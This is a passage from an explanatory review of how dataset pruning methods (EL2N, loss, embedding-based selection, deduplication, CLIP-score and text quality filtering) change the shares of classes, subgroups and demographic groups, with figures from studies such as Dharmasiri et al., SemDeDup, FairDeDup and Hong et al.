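Small classes don't always get the highest scores. *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses digital models and scans of objects such as doors and tables. Class sizes in such collections usually differ because some objects are easier to find or are modelled more often. In ShapeNet55, which has 55 classes, the largest class has 6,747 training examples and the smallest has 44. The largest class is about 14 times the size of the smallest in ModelNet40, and about five times in ScanObjectNN.

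One study measured how closely four signals followed class size, and how unequal the classes were after selection. The embedding signal is an example's distance from the centre of its class, and entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction is.

| Signal | Correlation with class size | Imbalance after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.64 | 40.9 |
| EL2N | 0.59 | 33.0 |
| Entropy | 0.73 | 7.8 |
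| Embedding | −0.31 | 1.9 |

The positive correlations mean that larger classes had higher loss and higher EL2N. Selecting by these scores kept mostly examples from large classes, as happens when the rule keeps the highest scores. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, the same rule would favor small classes.

How the datasets were made may explain the difference. Researchers make long-tailed CIFAR-10 by deleting pictures from classes that started equal in size, so the small classes are about as varied as the large ones but have fewer pictures. In collections of real objects, larger classes can also be more varied. Zhao and colleagues note that the large classes in 3D data still vary a lot internally. If tables come in more shapes than some rare object does, a network may keep making errors on tables after it has learned the rare object. This is only a plausible explanation, but it is a reason not to assume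 that keeping the hardest examples protects small classes.

The ratios in the last column are harder to interpret than the order of the signals, because an imbalance of 41 would be about three times ModelNet40's original imbalance but only about a quarter of ShapeNet55's. The overlap between the scores of examples from large and small classes is clearer. It was 96% for embedding distance, but only 30% for EL2N and 26% for loss. With so little overlap, any single threshold for the whole dataset treats large and small classes very differently.

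The choice greatly affected the trained models. Zhao and colleagues selected 1,100 examples from ShapeNet55, under 3% of the data. They reported overall accuracy, which counts every test example equally and so depends mostly on common classes, and mean class accuracy, which gives each class the same weight.

| Selection across the whole dataset | Overall accuracy | Mean class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
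| Loss | 60.13% | 25.34% |
| EL2N | 62.53% | 23.17% |
| Gradient length | 67.39% | 27.18% |
| Entropy | 75.59% | 33.00% |
| Herding | 83.99% | 62.18% |
| K-centre | 80.99% | 72.73% |
| Facility location | 87.71% | 73.25% |

Facility location searches for a subset such that every training example is similar to at least one example in it. Like herding and k-centre, it uses embeddings. All three did far better on small classes than the scores based on the classifier's output or its gradient. With EL2N, mean class accuracy was 23%, about what a model would get if it recognised 13 of the 55 classes perfectly and never recognised the other 42.

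Enlarging the EL2N subset from 550 to 2,200 examples hardly helped the neglected classes. Overall accuracy rose by almost 14 points, but mean class accuracy rose by less than six. With entropy, mean class accuracy rose by 17 points over the same range.

Herding roughly preserves class shares, while k-centre ignores class sizes. Herding had better overall accuracy, but k-centre had better mean class accuracy. K-centre's advantage didn't carry over to ScanObjectNN, a dataset of real scans. With 300 chosen examples, its mean class accuracy was 39.09%, compared with 53.77% for herding. Scans contain more flaws than computer-made models, and k-centre tends to pick outliers, so it may have filled the subset with bad examples. That would lower accuracy even if every class had a fair number of examples.

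In these comparisons, the final models also learned from a teacher network trained on the full dataset. The teacher's predictions contain some information about classes that are barely present in the subset, so the figures for the worst methods might have been even lower if the models had learned only from the subset's labels.

The problem is also smaller when the original dataset is less imbalanced and the subset is larger. With 1,600 of the 9,840 examples in ModelNet40, EL2N gave a mean class accuracy of 82.83%, about five points below k-centre.

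### What class-balanced benchmarks hide

Many published comparisons of pruning methods don't show how pruning changes class shares, because the experimenters fixed those shares. Xu and colleagues point out that most methods either ignore classes or take the same number of examples from each. Guo and colleagues took equal numbers in all their tests, and Liu and Han also fixed the count for every class. When equal numbers are taken from a balanced dataset, every class has a retention rate equal to the density and a ratio of shares of exactly 1, whatever the method would have selected without that constraint.

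The accuracy tables from these benchmarks therefore don't predict what happens when someone runs the same method on a whole dataset. The difference was large on ShapeNet55, where Zhao and colleagues also tested EL2N with class balancing, again keeping 1,100 examples. Balancing raised mean class accuracy from 23.17% to 79.26% and overall accuracy from 62.53% to 82.89%. A benchmark that included only the balanced version would make EL2N seem a reasonable choice for this dataset.

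Sorscher and colleagues partly applied this correction in their ImageNet experiments. They compared eight existing measures and two of their own, keeping the hardest examples each time. The growing imbalance mentioned earlier appeared with all ten, and accuracy suffered. They therefore used a 50% class-balancing ratio, which limits how unequal the classes can become, in all their ImageNet experiments. These include the one in which dropping 20% of the images slightly improved on random pruning. They describe the balancing as essential for maintaining performance.

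Sorscher and colleagues also looked at accuracy on individual ImageNet classes and found no substantial differences in how pruning affected them. Since they limited class imbalance when pruning, this is better evidence that pruning with such a limit does little harm to particular classes than that pruning in general treats classes alike. It doesn't contradict the losses that Vysogorets and colleagues found without any limit.

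Fixing the class counts can also make a method look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary EL2N on CIFAR-10 with a version that kept the same fraction of each class, choosing the hardest pictures. They made the same comparison for a second difficulty score and for Zheng and colleagues' coverage-based method. Equal class shares gave lower accuracy for all three methods at every density. The unequal shares seem to have helped, presumably by giving hard classes more pictures.

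By contrast, *Prune then distill*, a study of speech classification with up to 30 classes, found that pruning evenly across classes worked better than uneven pruning when little data remained. Class size may explain much of this disagreement. At a density of 0.1, CIFAR-10 still has an average of 500 images per class, so an easy class can lose half its images and still have 250. The 1,100 examples from ShapeNet55 are only 20 per class, and a class that loses most of those is almost absent. Zhang and colleagues also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which probably needed fewer images to recognise an easy class.

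"Class-balanced" can also mean keeping either the same number of examples from each class or the same fraction. The two are identical on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so papers that use only those datasets don't need to distinguish them. On ShapeNet55, taking 20 examples from each class keeps 45% of the smallest class and 0.3% of the largest. The smallest class then has 17 times its original share, and the largest has about a ninth. Taking the same fraction from each class would preserve the shares but leave the smallest class with one example.

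## How pruning changes the share of groups within a class

Fixing the number of examples per class doesn't protect the groups within it, such as waterbirds on land. The Waterbirds training set contains 4,795 pictures:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Suppose we prune the training set to 480 pictures, 240 of each type of bird. Choosing at random within each type would keep about 12 landbirds on water and 12 waterbirds on land. If a pruning rule instead drops every picture of these two kinds, a model trained on the subset could classify every picture in it correctly from the background alone.

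Dharmasiri and colleagues measured this kind of loss on ten datasets with misleading patterns. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, and most of the blond people are women. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, which mention gender, race, religion or sexuality more often than others. Three of the five scores come from a trained query model: EL2N, forgetting and prediction entropy. The other two use embeddings. One measures an example's distance from the centre of its class, and the other its distance from the nearest of several cluster centres. They took equal numbers from each class wherever the classes were large enough, so their keep rules differ only in which members of a class they retain.

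### Bias level

In symbols, the bias level introduced earlier is

bias level = max P(a|y) / P(a)

where y stands for a class, a for a misleading attribute such as a water background, and the maximum runs over all pairs of the two. In the full Waterbirds data, 95% of waterbirds are on water, compared with 26% of all birds, so the bias level is 0.95 / 0.259 = 3.67. If both types of bird were equally common, half of all birds would be on water and the bias level would be 1.9. The pattern within each class would be just as strong, so bias levels are comparable only between datasets with the same class mix.

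With two equal classes, the bias level can't exceed 2, which it reaches when some attribute appears in only one class. The bias level doesn't show which attribute goes with which class, so a subset with 77% of its birds on the unusual background would have the same bias level as one with 23%.

Urbancars-C, the set of car photographs mentioned earlier, has 8,000 training pictures, of which 400 are bias-conflicting. If the pattern stays equally strong in both classes, the bias levels already given for its 10% subsets translate into these counts:

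| Subset of 800 | Bias level | Bias-conflicting pictures | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest by EL2N | 1.54 | about 184 | 46% |
| Random | 1.92 | about 32 | 8% |
| Easiest by EL2N | 2.0 | about 0 | about 0% |

All three subsets have the same class counts.

### Which scores find bias-conflicting examples

Pruning by a score can shift group shares only if the score ranks the groups differently. Dharmasiri and colleagues used average precision to test whether scores do this. They sorted the examples by score and, at each bias-conflicting example, calculated the fraction of examples up to that point that were bias-conflicting. They then averaged these fractions. A random order gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of bias-conflicting examples in the data.

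EL2N and entropy did substantially better than random order on all five datasets that the researchers examined most closely. Forgetting was less consistent. Its average precision on Waterbirds was 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for random order. The gap was smaller on MetaShift, at 35.9% compared with 30.4%. In that dataset, the model must tell cats, which are usually indoors, from dogs, which are usually outdoors.

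The embedding scores contained little information about groups on the more realistic datasets. Ordering examples by distance from the class centre gave 5.2% on Urbancars-C and 37.3% on CivilComments, while random order gave 5.0% and 38.2%. The models that produced the embeddings hadn't been trained on these datasets, so they hadn't learned the misleading patterns in them. Training the models on the dataset first usually changed little, though it raised the CivilComments figure to 45.8%.

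Dharmasiri and colleagues conclude that embedding scores are less likely to strengthen a misleading pattern by accident. That holds for Urbancars-C, where the cluster-distance score gave a bias level of 1.92 or 1.93 under every keep rule. But on Waterbirds, the same score gave bias levels from 1.89 to 2.00, against 1.87 for a random subset. The researchers call these similar, but 2.00 is the maximum. In a subset with about 240 birds of each type, a level of 2.00 means that at least one background appeared with only one type of bird, so at least one group was missing. On three other datasets, including CelebA, the two kinds of score were about equally informative about groups.

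Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, explain that common scores sort examples this way because they depend largely on the misleading feature, and so don't properly measure how hard the relevant feature is to learn. For example, these scores may rate a blurred waterbird over water as easy and a clear one on land as hard. They propose scoring the difficulty of the two features separately.

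The length of training also matters. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports that once a model has trained to completion, its loss no longer separates bias-conflicting examples from the rest, because the model has memorised them. EL2N should stop separating them too, so a long-trained query model may change group shares less than the one that Dharmasiri and colleagues trained for 20 epochs on most of their image datasets. Instead of using loss, Kumar applies a fixed disturbance to every input and checks which predictions flip, because predictions on memorised exceptions flip more easily. Using the examples found this way to rebalance training, without pruning, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using true group labels.

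### Worst-group accuracy

Dharmasiri and colleagues then trained a new model on each subset. These are the worst-group accuracies at a density of 0.4, where EL2N determined which examples were hardest and easiest. For the last column, they used the true group labels to draw a random subset with the groups as equal in size as possible.

| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
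| Coloured MNIST | 62.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 84.4% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| Urbancars-A | 16.8% | 23.2% | 7.2% | 50.4% |
| Urbancars-B | 44.8% | 52.0% | 15.6% | 64.0% |
| Urbancars-C | 52.0% | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.6% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| NICO-spurious | 44.0% | 44.0% | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |
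| CelebA | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

Average accuracy on Waterbirds was 98.0% with the hardest pictures and 95.2% with the easiest. This difference of less than three points hides a 44-point difference in the worst group's accuracy.

Keeping the hardest examples beat random pruning on six datasets, tied on one and lost on three. CelebA was the only dataset where the order reversed completely. On CivilComments, random pruning did best, followed by keeping the hardest examples, then keeping the easiest.

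The CelebA training set has only about 24,000 photographs of blond people, too few to fill half of a 40% subset, which is about 32,500. Every rule therefore kept all of them and differed only in which photographs of non-blond people it kept, so the result can't be explained by the loss of blond men, the smallest group. The easiest non-blond people are presumably those with plainly dark hair, and a model trained on them would tend to label doubtful cases blond. This should improve accuracy on blond men but cause more mistakes on everyone else. The average accuracies are consistent with this, at 88.0% with the easiest examples, 93.4% with a random subset and 94.9% with the hardest.

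At a density of 0.6, an even split between the classes would require 1,438 waterbirds, but the Waterbirds training set has only 1,113. Every pruning rule therefore kept all the waterbirds, including the 56 on land. But worst-group accuracy was 26.5% when the easiest pictures were kept and 73.2% when the hardest were kept, so the choice of landbirds must have caused the gap. If the easiest landbirds are nearly all on land, a model trained on them sees almost no landbirds on water and can rely on water to identify waterbirds.

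Individual figures in these results are unreliable, especially for CelebA. As the density of the random subset rose from 0.05 to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, worst-group accuracy on CelebA went from 47.2% to 75.6%, 58.9% and 73.3%. More data shouldn't lower accuracy by 17 points, as it did between densities 0.1 and 0.4, so much of this variation is probably chance.

### Why small hardest-first subsets fail

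The subsets of the hardest examples always had lower bias levels than the random subsets, but at low densities their worst-group accuracy was often far lower too. Each cell below shows the percentage for the hardest examples by EL2N, then the percentage for a random subset.

| Density | Waterbirds | Urbancars-C | MetaShift | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31.9 / 44.7 | 27.2 / 44.4 | 6.2 / 55.4 | 7.2 / 66.6 |
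| 0.1 | 68.5 / 40.5 | 53.6 / 48.8 | 11.4 / 58.5 | 5.0 / 77.9 |
| 0.4 | 74.6 / 58.2 | 54.0 / 52.0 | 78.5 / 73.8 | 63.0 / 77.4 |
| 0.6 | 73.2 / 67.3 | 54.4 / 49.2 | 70.8 / 75.4 | 55.4 / 72.4 |

Too little training isn't the cause, because every model received the same number of updates. A model trained on 5% of the data went through it 20 times as often as a model trained on all the data.

When trained on the hardest 10% of CivilComments, the model had an average accuracy of 10.0% on a task with two classes, where guessing would give 50%. It must have learned roughly the reverse of the correct rule. This can happen because the query model confidently puts the examples with the highest EL2N in the wrong class. Toxic comments in this subset tend to look harmless and harmless ones toxic, so a new model that sees only these comments learns to associate harmless-looking text with toxicity. As earlier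 sections described, hardest-first subsets also concentrate label errors, which would have the same effect.

Keeping the easiest examples avoids this collapse, but the average accuracy then hides poor performance on the worst group. With 5% of Waterbirds, this method gave an average accuracy of 94.8%, close to the 95.3% from a random subset, but its worst-group accuracy was only 24.8%, compared with 44.7% for the random subset.

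Dharmasiri and colleagues also tried three compromises: leaving out the hardest 3%, keeping the examples nearest the median, and sampling from all levels of difficulty. All three made the misleading pattern stronger than keeping the hardest examples did, yet they improved worst-group accuracy where the hardest-first rule had failed badly, though none helped in every case. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy under the median rule was 11 points higher than under the hardest-first rule at a density of 0.05, but 21 points lower at 0.1.

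### Equal groups, different members

To separate the effect of group shares from that of difficulty, Dharmasiri and colleagues used the true group labels to build three kinds of subset from Waterbirds and Urbancars-C. All three contained the same number of examples from each group. Within each group, they picked random examples for the first kind, the hardest examples by EL2N for the second, and the easiest for the third.

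The three choices therefore gave identical bias levels at each density. Worst-group accuracy still differed, and taking the hardest members gave results similar to or worse than the other two choices. So a fair share of the subset is not enough to protect a group if the chosen members are poor examples to learn from. Some methods for reducing bias risk choosing the hardest members, because they use difficulty to find bias-conflicting examples and then balance the data with them.

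Balancing the groups can still help greatly when the examples within each group are chosen at random. Training on a balanced random subset with 5% of Waterbirds, about 240 pictures, gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.0%. Training on a random subset twelve times as large, without balancing, gave 67.3%, though average accuracy was five percentage points higher.

Adding pictures to the balanced subset lowered worst-group accuracy to 83.3% at a density of 0.4 and 77.6% at 0.6. There are only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, so a larger subset can't stay balanced. At 0.6, the subset contains every waterbird, and 95% of them are on water, as in the full dataset.

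### How far the advice holds

When group labels aren't available, Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest keeping the hardest examples, and keeping enough of them that the subset performs at least about as well as a random subset of the same size. Average accuracy is the obvious way to compare the two, since it doesn't require group labels.

The results can be used to test the advice. At a density of 0.4, the hardest subset roughly matched or beat the random one in average accuracy on eight datasets. Its worst-group accuracy was higher than the random subset's on six of these, equal on one, and 20.6 points lower on CelebA. Following the advice would have correctly ruled out the hardest subsets of CivilComments and MultiNLI.

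At a density of 0.6, the advice did no better than chance. Nine datasets passed the check, but the hardest subset had higher worst-group accuracy than a random subset on only four and lower on five. On CivilComments, the hardest subset's average accuracy was two points higher than the random subset's, but its worst-group accuracy was 17 points lower. MultiNLI failed the check, although its worst group did better with the hardest subset. Some differences are small enough to be chance, but the large ones show that good average accuracy doesn't guarantee that a hardest-first subset is safe for every group. Even a small validation set with group labels would be a better check.

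### Gender in text data

Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, used pruning to make text classifiers treat men and women more alike. They began with an existing method that adds a copy of every sentence with its names and gendered words swapped. For example, "He explained the situation to her" becomes "She explained the situation to him", and the copy keeps the original label. This trains the model to give the same answer regardless of gender, but it doubles the training data.

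They scored each pair of sentences by how much swapping the gender changes the model's raw outputs f:

GE = ‖f(sentence) − f(swapped sentence)‖

The formula for GE (gender equity) resembles EL2N, but compares two predictions instead of a prediction and a label. A sentence without gendered words scores zero because its copy is identical. Zayed and colleagues calculated the score after one epoch and averaged it over five training runs. They then kept a random subset of the original sentences, plus the swapped copies with the highest scores.

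The tests used two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect sexism on Twitter and toxicity in two other collections of comments. The main fairness measure was one minus the difference in how often the model labels test sentences toxic or sexist before and after swapping the gender. In every case, models trained on the pruned data were fairer than models trained on all the originals and copies, and they used at most half as much data. A standard measure of classification performance fell by no more than 3% compared with ordinary training.

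Zayed and colleagues also kept all the original sentences and compared ways of choosing the copies. Fairness improved faster with GE than with EL2N, GraNd, forgetting or random choice. The exception was RoBERTa on Wikipedia comments, where EL2N and GraNd did about as well as GE and chose many of the same sentences.

Part of the advantage over the full data may come from having more versions to choose from. The study tested 18 mixtures of originals and copies and reported the one with the best fairness score that met the performance limit, while the full data allowed only one version. Choosing both originals and copies at random, with the same search over mixtures, also did fairly well.

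The study measures the fairness of the trained model but doesn't count how many sentences about men and women remain. The Wikipedia comments contain 54,357 male pronouns and 11,540 female pronouns. Random pruning of the originals preserves this ratio on average, and the swapped copies reverse it. Keeping equal random fractions of both would therefore balance the pronouns on average, in both toxic and harmless comments. But the best mixture for BERT was 30% of the originals and 10% of the copies, chosen by GE, so the balance of the final dataset is unknown. The study also doesn't show how ordinary pruning by EL2N or forgetting changes gender shares in text.

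### Face-recognition data

In face recognition, each person is usually a separate class, so a demographic group is a set of classes rather than part of one. Pruning can shrink a group by removing people or by keeping fewer photographs of each person. Published work on pruning face data offers little evidence on whether this happens. The three studies below don't report accuracy or retention rates by skin tone, gender or age. Some use test sets with "age" in the name, but these measure whether a model can match photographs of the same person taken years apart, not whether it works equally well for old and young people.

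*DiffProb* (Caldeira, Kolf and colleagues, 2025) prunes each person's photographs separately. It sorts them by the probability that a query model assigns to the correct person, and drops any photograph whose probability is almost the same as that of the last one kept. Each person keeps at least five photographs, or all of them if they had fewer than five. With half the data, average accuracy on five test sets was 94.31%, compared with 94.65% with all the data and 93.36% with random pruning.

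This rule keeps everyone in the dataset but could still change the demographic mix of the photographs. If the model recognises someone almost perfectly, that person's probabilities all lie close to 1, so the rule drops many of their photographs. A group that the model recognises less well would probably have more varied probabilities and make up a larger share of the remaining photographs. An optional cleaning step works against this increase because it removes every photograph that the model assigns to the wrong person. Caldeira and colleagues have released their pruned datasets, so researchers with demographic labels could measure the net effect.

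DiffProb was presented as the first pruning method for face recognition, but Chen, Huang and colleagues had proposed one earlier, in *Face-NMS* (2021). For each person, Face-NMS keeps the photograph farthest from that person's average embedding, drops all photographs that closely resemble it, and repeats this with the rest. On most tests, a model trained on 60% of a dataset of 5.8 million photographs matched the accuracy of one trained on the full dataset.

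The pruning method in *Face-NMS* made the number of photographs per person more unequal relative to the average, with the ratio of the standard deviation to the average rising from 0.60 to 0.75. *Face-NMS* describes the numbers as more balanced because the standard deviation fell from 40.8 to 30.4. But the average also fell, from 67.9 to 40.6, and removing the same fraction of each person's photographs would have lowered the standard deviation to about 24. If people from some groups started with fewer or more repetitive photographs, the method could also change the groups' shares.

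Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Different Defects, Different Effects*, removed near-duplicates from a set of 5.2 million face photographs. This cut the data by 15.4% without removing anyone entirely, but some people lost a larger share of their photographs than others. Among those who lost any, the average loss was 16% and the median 12%. As a control, the researchers removed photographs at random, taking as many from each person as they had when removing near-duplicates. Average accuracy was 97.27% without the near-duplicates and 97.18% with the control. Both sets have the same number of photographs of each person, and therefore the same demographic shares, so the comparison isolates the effect of which photographs were removed. The same design would work well for studying groups.

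Demographic shares alone wouldn't show whether the trained model is fair. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) drew training subsets with different racial mixes and measured how much accuracy varied between racial groups. Some skewed subsets gave smaller differences than balanced ones, sometimes much smaller. Studies of pruned face data would therefore need to report each group's accuracy as well as its share.

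## Demographic groups in pruned web-scale data

Face-recognition datasets record who is in each photograph, but data collected from the web usually has neither class labels nor group labels. Web image datasets pair each picture with text from its web page, and researchers train models such as CLIP on these pairs. CLIP embeds pictures and texts in the same space, with each picture close to a fitting caption. Language models train on the text of web pages alone. Without labels, researchers cannot compute an EL2N score or fix the number of examples per class, so they prune by removing near-duplicates or dropping examples that score badly on some measure of quality.

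### Removing near-duplicates

A search for identical files misses copies of a photograph with a different crop or colour filter. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, found such copies by comparing embeddings:

1. Embed every image with a pretrained CLIP model, ignoring the captions.
2. Sort the embeddings into 50,000 clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.
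3. Within each cluster, compute the cosine similarity of every pair. Two images count as duplicates if their similarity is above 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen threshold.
4. From each set of duplicates, keep the image least similar to the cluster centre and drop the others.

Clustering saves time because comparing all pairs among n images takes about n² comparisons, while comparing only within k equally sized clusters takes about n²/k.

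Abbas and colleagues ran this on 440 million pairs from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "image not found" icon. Removing 37% of the data did not lower CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, and removing 50% lowered it by less than half a percentage point.

Not all of that 50% were copies. Halving the dataset took a threshold of roughly ε = 0.12, and at loose thresholds many matched pairs are different photographs of similar things, so heavy deduplication also thins out common subjects. Like k-centre, it keeps more of a group's pictures if they are spread out in the embedding space. Suppose a dataset has 900 pictures of group A and 100 of group B. If A's pictures come in sets of three near-copies and B's are all distinct, 300 of A and 100 of B remain, and B's share rises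 from 10% to 25%. If A's are all distinct and B's come in sets of five, B's share falls to about 2%. B's pictures could form such sets because websites copied them, or because the embedding model is poor at telling members of B apart. B would lose the same number of pictures either way, but in the second case they were not really redundant.

The choice of which duplicate to keep hardly affects accuracy, so users can choose by some other criterion. With 40% of the data left, Abbas and colleagues measured 66.90% accuracy when they kept the image farthest from the cluster centre, 66.90% when they kept a random one, and 66.73% when they kept the nearest. Nvidia's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes removing about 30% of a video dataset this way, keeping the highest-resolution copy. For text, *CuraWeb* (2026) replaces the usual fixed threshold with a softer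 voting rule for similarities between 0.90 and 1, because a hard cutoff also removed useful technical documents.

### What deduplication did to a CLIP model

In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether deduplication makes a model treat demographic groups less equally. They trained one CLIP model on the 375 million pairs of LAION-400M that were still online, one on the half that SemDeDup kept, and one on a half chosen by their own method, FairDeDup. Overall accuracy barely changed. The correct ImageNet class was among the model's top five guesses 89.9% of the time with the full data and 89.7% with either half.

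To compare groups, they used FACET, a set of photographs in which reviewers labelled each person's role (such as nurse or dancer), perceived gender, skin tone and age. For each role, they measured recall, which for nurses is the fraction of pictures of nurses that the model recognises as nurses, and took the difference between two groups. Each cell shows the average gap across roles, then the largest gap for any role.

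| Groups compared | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine | 0.104 / 0.303 | 0.113 / 0.346 | 0.109 / 0.298 |
| Lighter and darker skin | 0.100 / 0.354 | 0.112 / 0.342 | 0.105 / 0.320 |
| Middle-aged and younger | 0.063 / 0.268 | 0.059 / 0.230 | 0.075 / 0.225 |
| Middle-aged and older | 0.098 / 0.252 | 0.096 / 0.248 | 0.087 / 0.153 |

With SemDeDup, the average gender gap grew by about one percentage point and the average skin-tone gap by slightly more, while the age gaps shrank. With only one model per dataset, differences this small could partly be chance. The largest gender gap rose from 30 to 35 points, which is more worrying, although the maximum over many roles is a noisy measure.

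Slyman and colleagues also found more gender bias after SemDeDup pruning in a search test on FairFace, a set of labelled faces. They searched for descriptions that apply equally to anyone, such as "a photo of a smart person", and counted who appeared in the top 1,000 results. The favoured gender typically appeared about 13% more often than its share of the faces would predict with the full training data, and about 17% more often with the pruned data.

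LAION has no demographic labels, so nobody knows how much SemDeDup changed its mix of people. Slyman and colleagues looked for a change by pruning FACET itself to half its size in ten separate runs, each with a different random clustering. The share of people outside the majority gender fell slightly, from 32.92% to 31.91%, a ratio of 0.97. These shares correspond to retention rates of 48.5% for the minority and 50.8% for the majority. The share with darker skin fell from 51.28% to 50.46%, and the share outside the majority age group fell from 44.74% to 43.62%.

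The direction is a little surprising, because we might expect female doctors to lie farther from the centre of a mostly male cluster, and keeping the farthest duplicate would then favour them. Either they don't lie farther out or something else outweighs the effect. FACET is also an imperfect stand-in for LAION. It is curated and presumably contains few real copies, so removing half of it drops many pictures that are merely alike. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes labels for the people in LAION-400M. With labels like these, researchers could directly count the groups before and after deduplication.

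### FairDeDup

Since the choice among duplicates hardly matters for accuracy, Slyman and colleagues used it to keep a wider range of people. They listed 110 descriptions that combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity, wrote three captions for each, and averaged the caption embeddings to get one prototype per description. FairDeDup embeds and clusters the images as SemDeDup does. Within each cluster it then works as follows:

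1. Pick an image that the procedure hasn't yet dealt with, and find all its near-duplicates.
2. Find the prototype to which the images kept so far are least similar on average.
3. Keep the near-duplicate most similar to that prototype, and drop the rest.
4. Update the averages and repeat until no images remain.

For the first set in a cluster there are no averages yet, so the method keeps the image with the highest average similarity to all the prototypes.

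FairDeDup balances each cluster separately, which prevents a false balance across clusters. If a cluster of doctors is mostly male and a cluster of nurses mostly female, balancing the two together could make up for missing female doctors by adding female nurses. But if k-means puts male and female dancers into separate clusters, FairDeDup can't balance dancers.

On the FACET photographs, SemDeDup reduced the minority gender's share, and FairDeDup recovered about two-fifths of that loss, bringing the share to 32.29%. The difference between the methods was consistent over the ten clusterings but was only 0.4 percentage points. A large effect would be hard to achieve this way, because FairDeDup can change the mix of groups only where a set of near-duplicates contains people from different groups.

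The trained model improved more than one would expect from these shares. FairDeDup had smaller gaps than SemDeDup for gender, skin tone and older people, and the largest gap between middle-aged and older people fell from 0.248 to 0.153. In the FairFace searches, FairDeDup reduced the imbalance by gender and race, and the imbalance by race was lower than with the full data.

The method did worse on some age comparisons. The average gap between middle-aged and younger people was 0.075, larger than with either SemDeDup or the full data. In the searches, the favoured age group appeared about 34% more often than its share, compared with 25% for SemDeDup and 27% for the full data. The average gender gap also remained slightly larger than with the full data. The method relies throughout on CLIP's representations of concepts such as "young woman" and "dark-skinned man", so errors in those representations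 carry over into the selection.

### Filtering by image-text match

The "full data" in these experiments had already been pruned. To build LAION-400M, its creators computed the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each image and its caption, called the CLIP score, and kept only pairs that scored at least 0.3. This removes pairs whose captions, such as "IMG_2041", have nothing to do with the picture. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) calls this method a very strong baseline, and the paper's own selection method did not beat it. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) explains that many later filters build on the method, for example by combining the score with similarity to ImageNet photographs.

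A group can lose share under such a filter in two ways. Suppose a filter keeps 80% of articles and 40% of product listings, whoever wrote them. If listings make up 20% of group A's pages and 60% of group B's, the filter keeps 72% of A and 56% of B. B loses share only because more of its pages are listings. Alternatively, the filter might keep 80% of A's articles and only 60% of B's, penalising B's pages for something other than their type. Overall retention rates can't distinguish the two cases, so an audit has to compare retention rates for pages of the same type.

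Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited the CLIP score on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a benchmark for filtering methods. Following the benchmark's own practice, they kept the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. They then used software to guess the gender of the person in about 11,000 pictures with a single face, and to detect the language of 100,000 captions. Their figures imply these rates and shares:

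| Group | Retention rate | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces labelled female | about 25% | 41% | 38% |
| Faces labelled male | about 29% | 59% | 62% |
| English captions | 48% | 36% | about 57% |
| Captions in other languages | about 20% | 64% | about 43% |

A second method, which guessed gender from each face's nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space, gave similar retention rates: 25% for female faces (608 of 2,444) and 28% for male faces (847 of 3,070). Among people under 20, female faces had the higher retention rate, while at older ages male faces did.

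Hong and colleagues describe a pattern of "exclusion amplification", in which groups that are already small also lose a larger share of their examples. The pattern fits gender and language but, by their own estimates, fits race less well. Pictures labelled Asian had the lowest retention rate and those labelled Black had the highest. Pictures labelled White, which made up two-thirds of the total, had the second lowest.

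The language gap is the easiest to explain. The original CLIP model learned from English captions, so it can give an accurate caption a low score just because it is in Thai. Language also explains part of the regional differences. Websites from Western countries had higher retention rates than others, but when Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the difference shrank and some non-Western regions had high retention rates.

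The gender gap is harder to interpret because captions with the word "woman" or "women" had a retention rate of 61%, twice the average, while pictures of female faces had a below-average rate. The two figures cover different sets of image-text pairs. A caption with the word "woman" is in English and probably describes the picture, whereas a picture of a woman may come with any text. Captions with words for LGBTQ+ identities had lower retention rates than captions with other identity words.

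Hong and colleagues acknowledge that websites with good captions may show some groups more often than others. Stock-photo sites had by far the highest retention rate of any category, so a group that appears often in stock photographs would make up a larger share of the filtered data even if CLIP scored all faces alike. The audit therefore shows that the filter changed the mix of people, but not that CLIP would score the same page differently if the page showed someone else. A better test of that would compare pictures of men and women from the same sites, with similarly detailed captions.

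### Filtering text by quality

Many text filters score a page by how closely it resembles a reference collection. The filter for GPT-3, an early large language model, was a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from ordinary web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and used it to score 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers.

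Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas had higher average scores. With other factors held constant, a fully rural county scored about 7 percentage points below a fully urban one, and doubling local home values added one point. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. These average scores don't show how many articles from each area a filter would drop.

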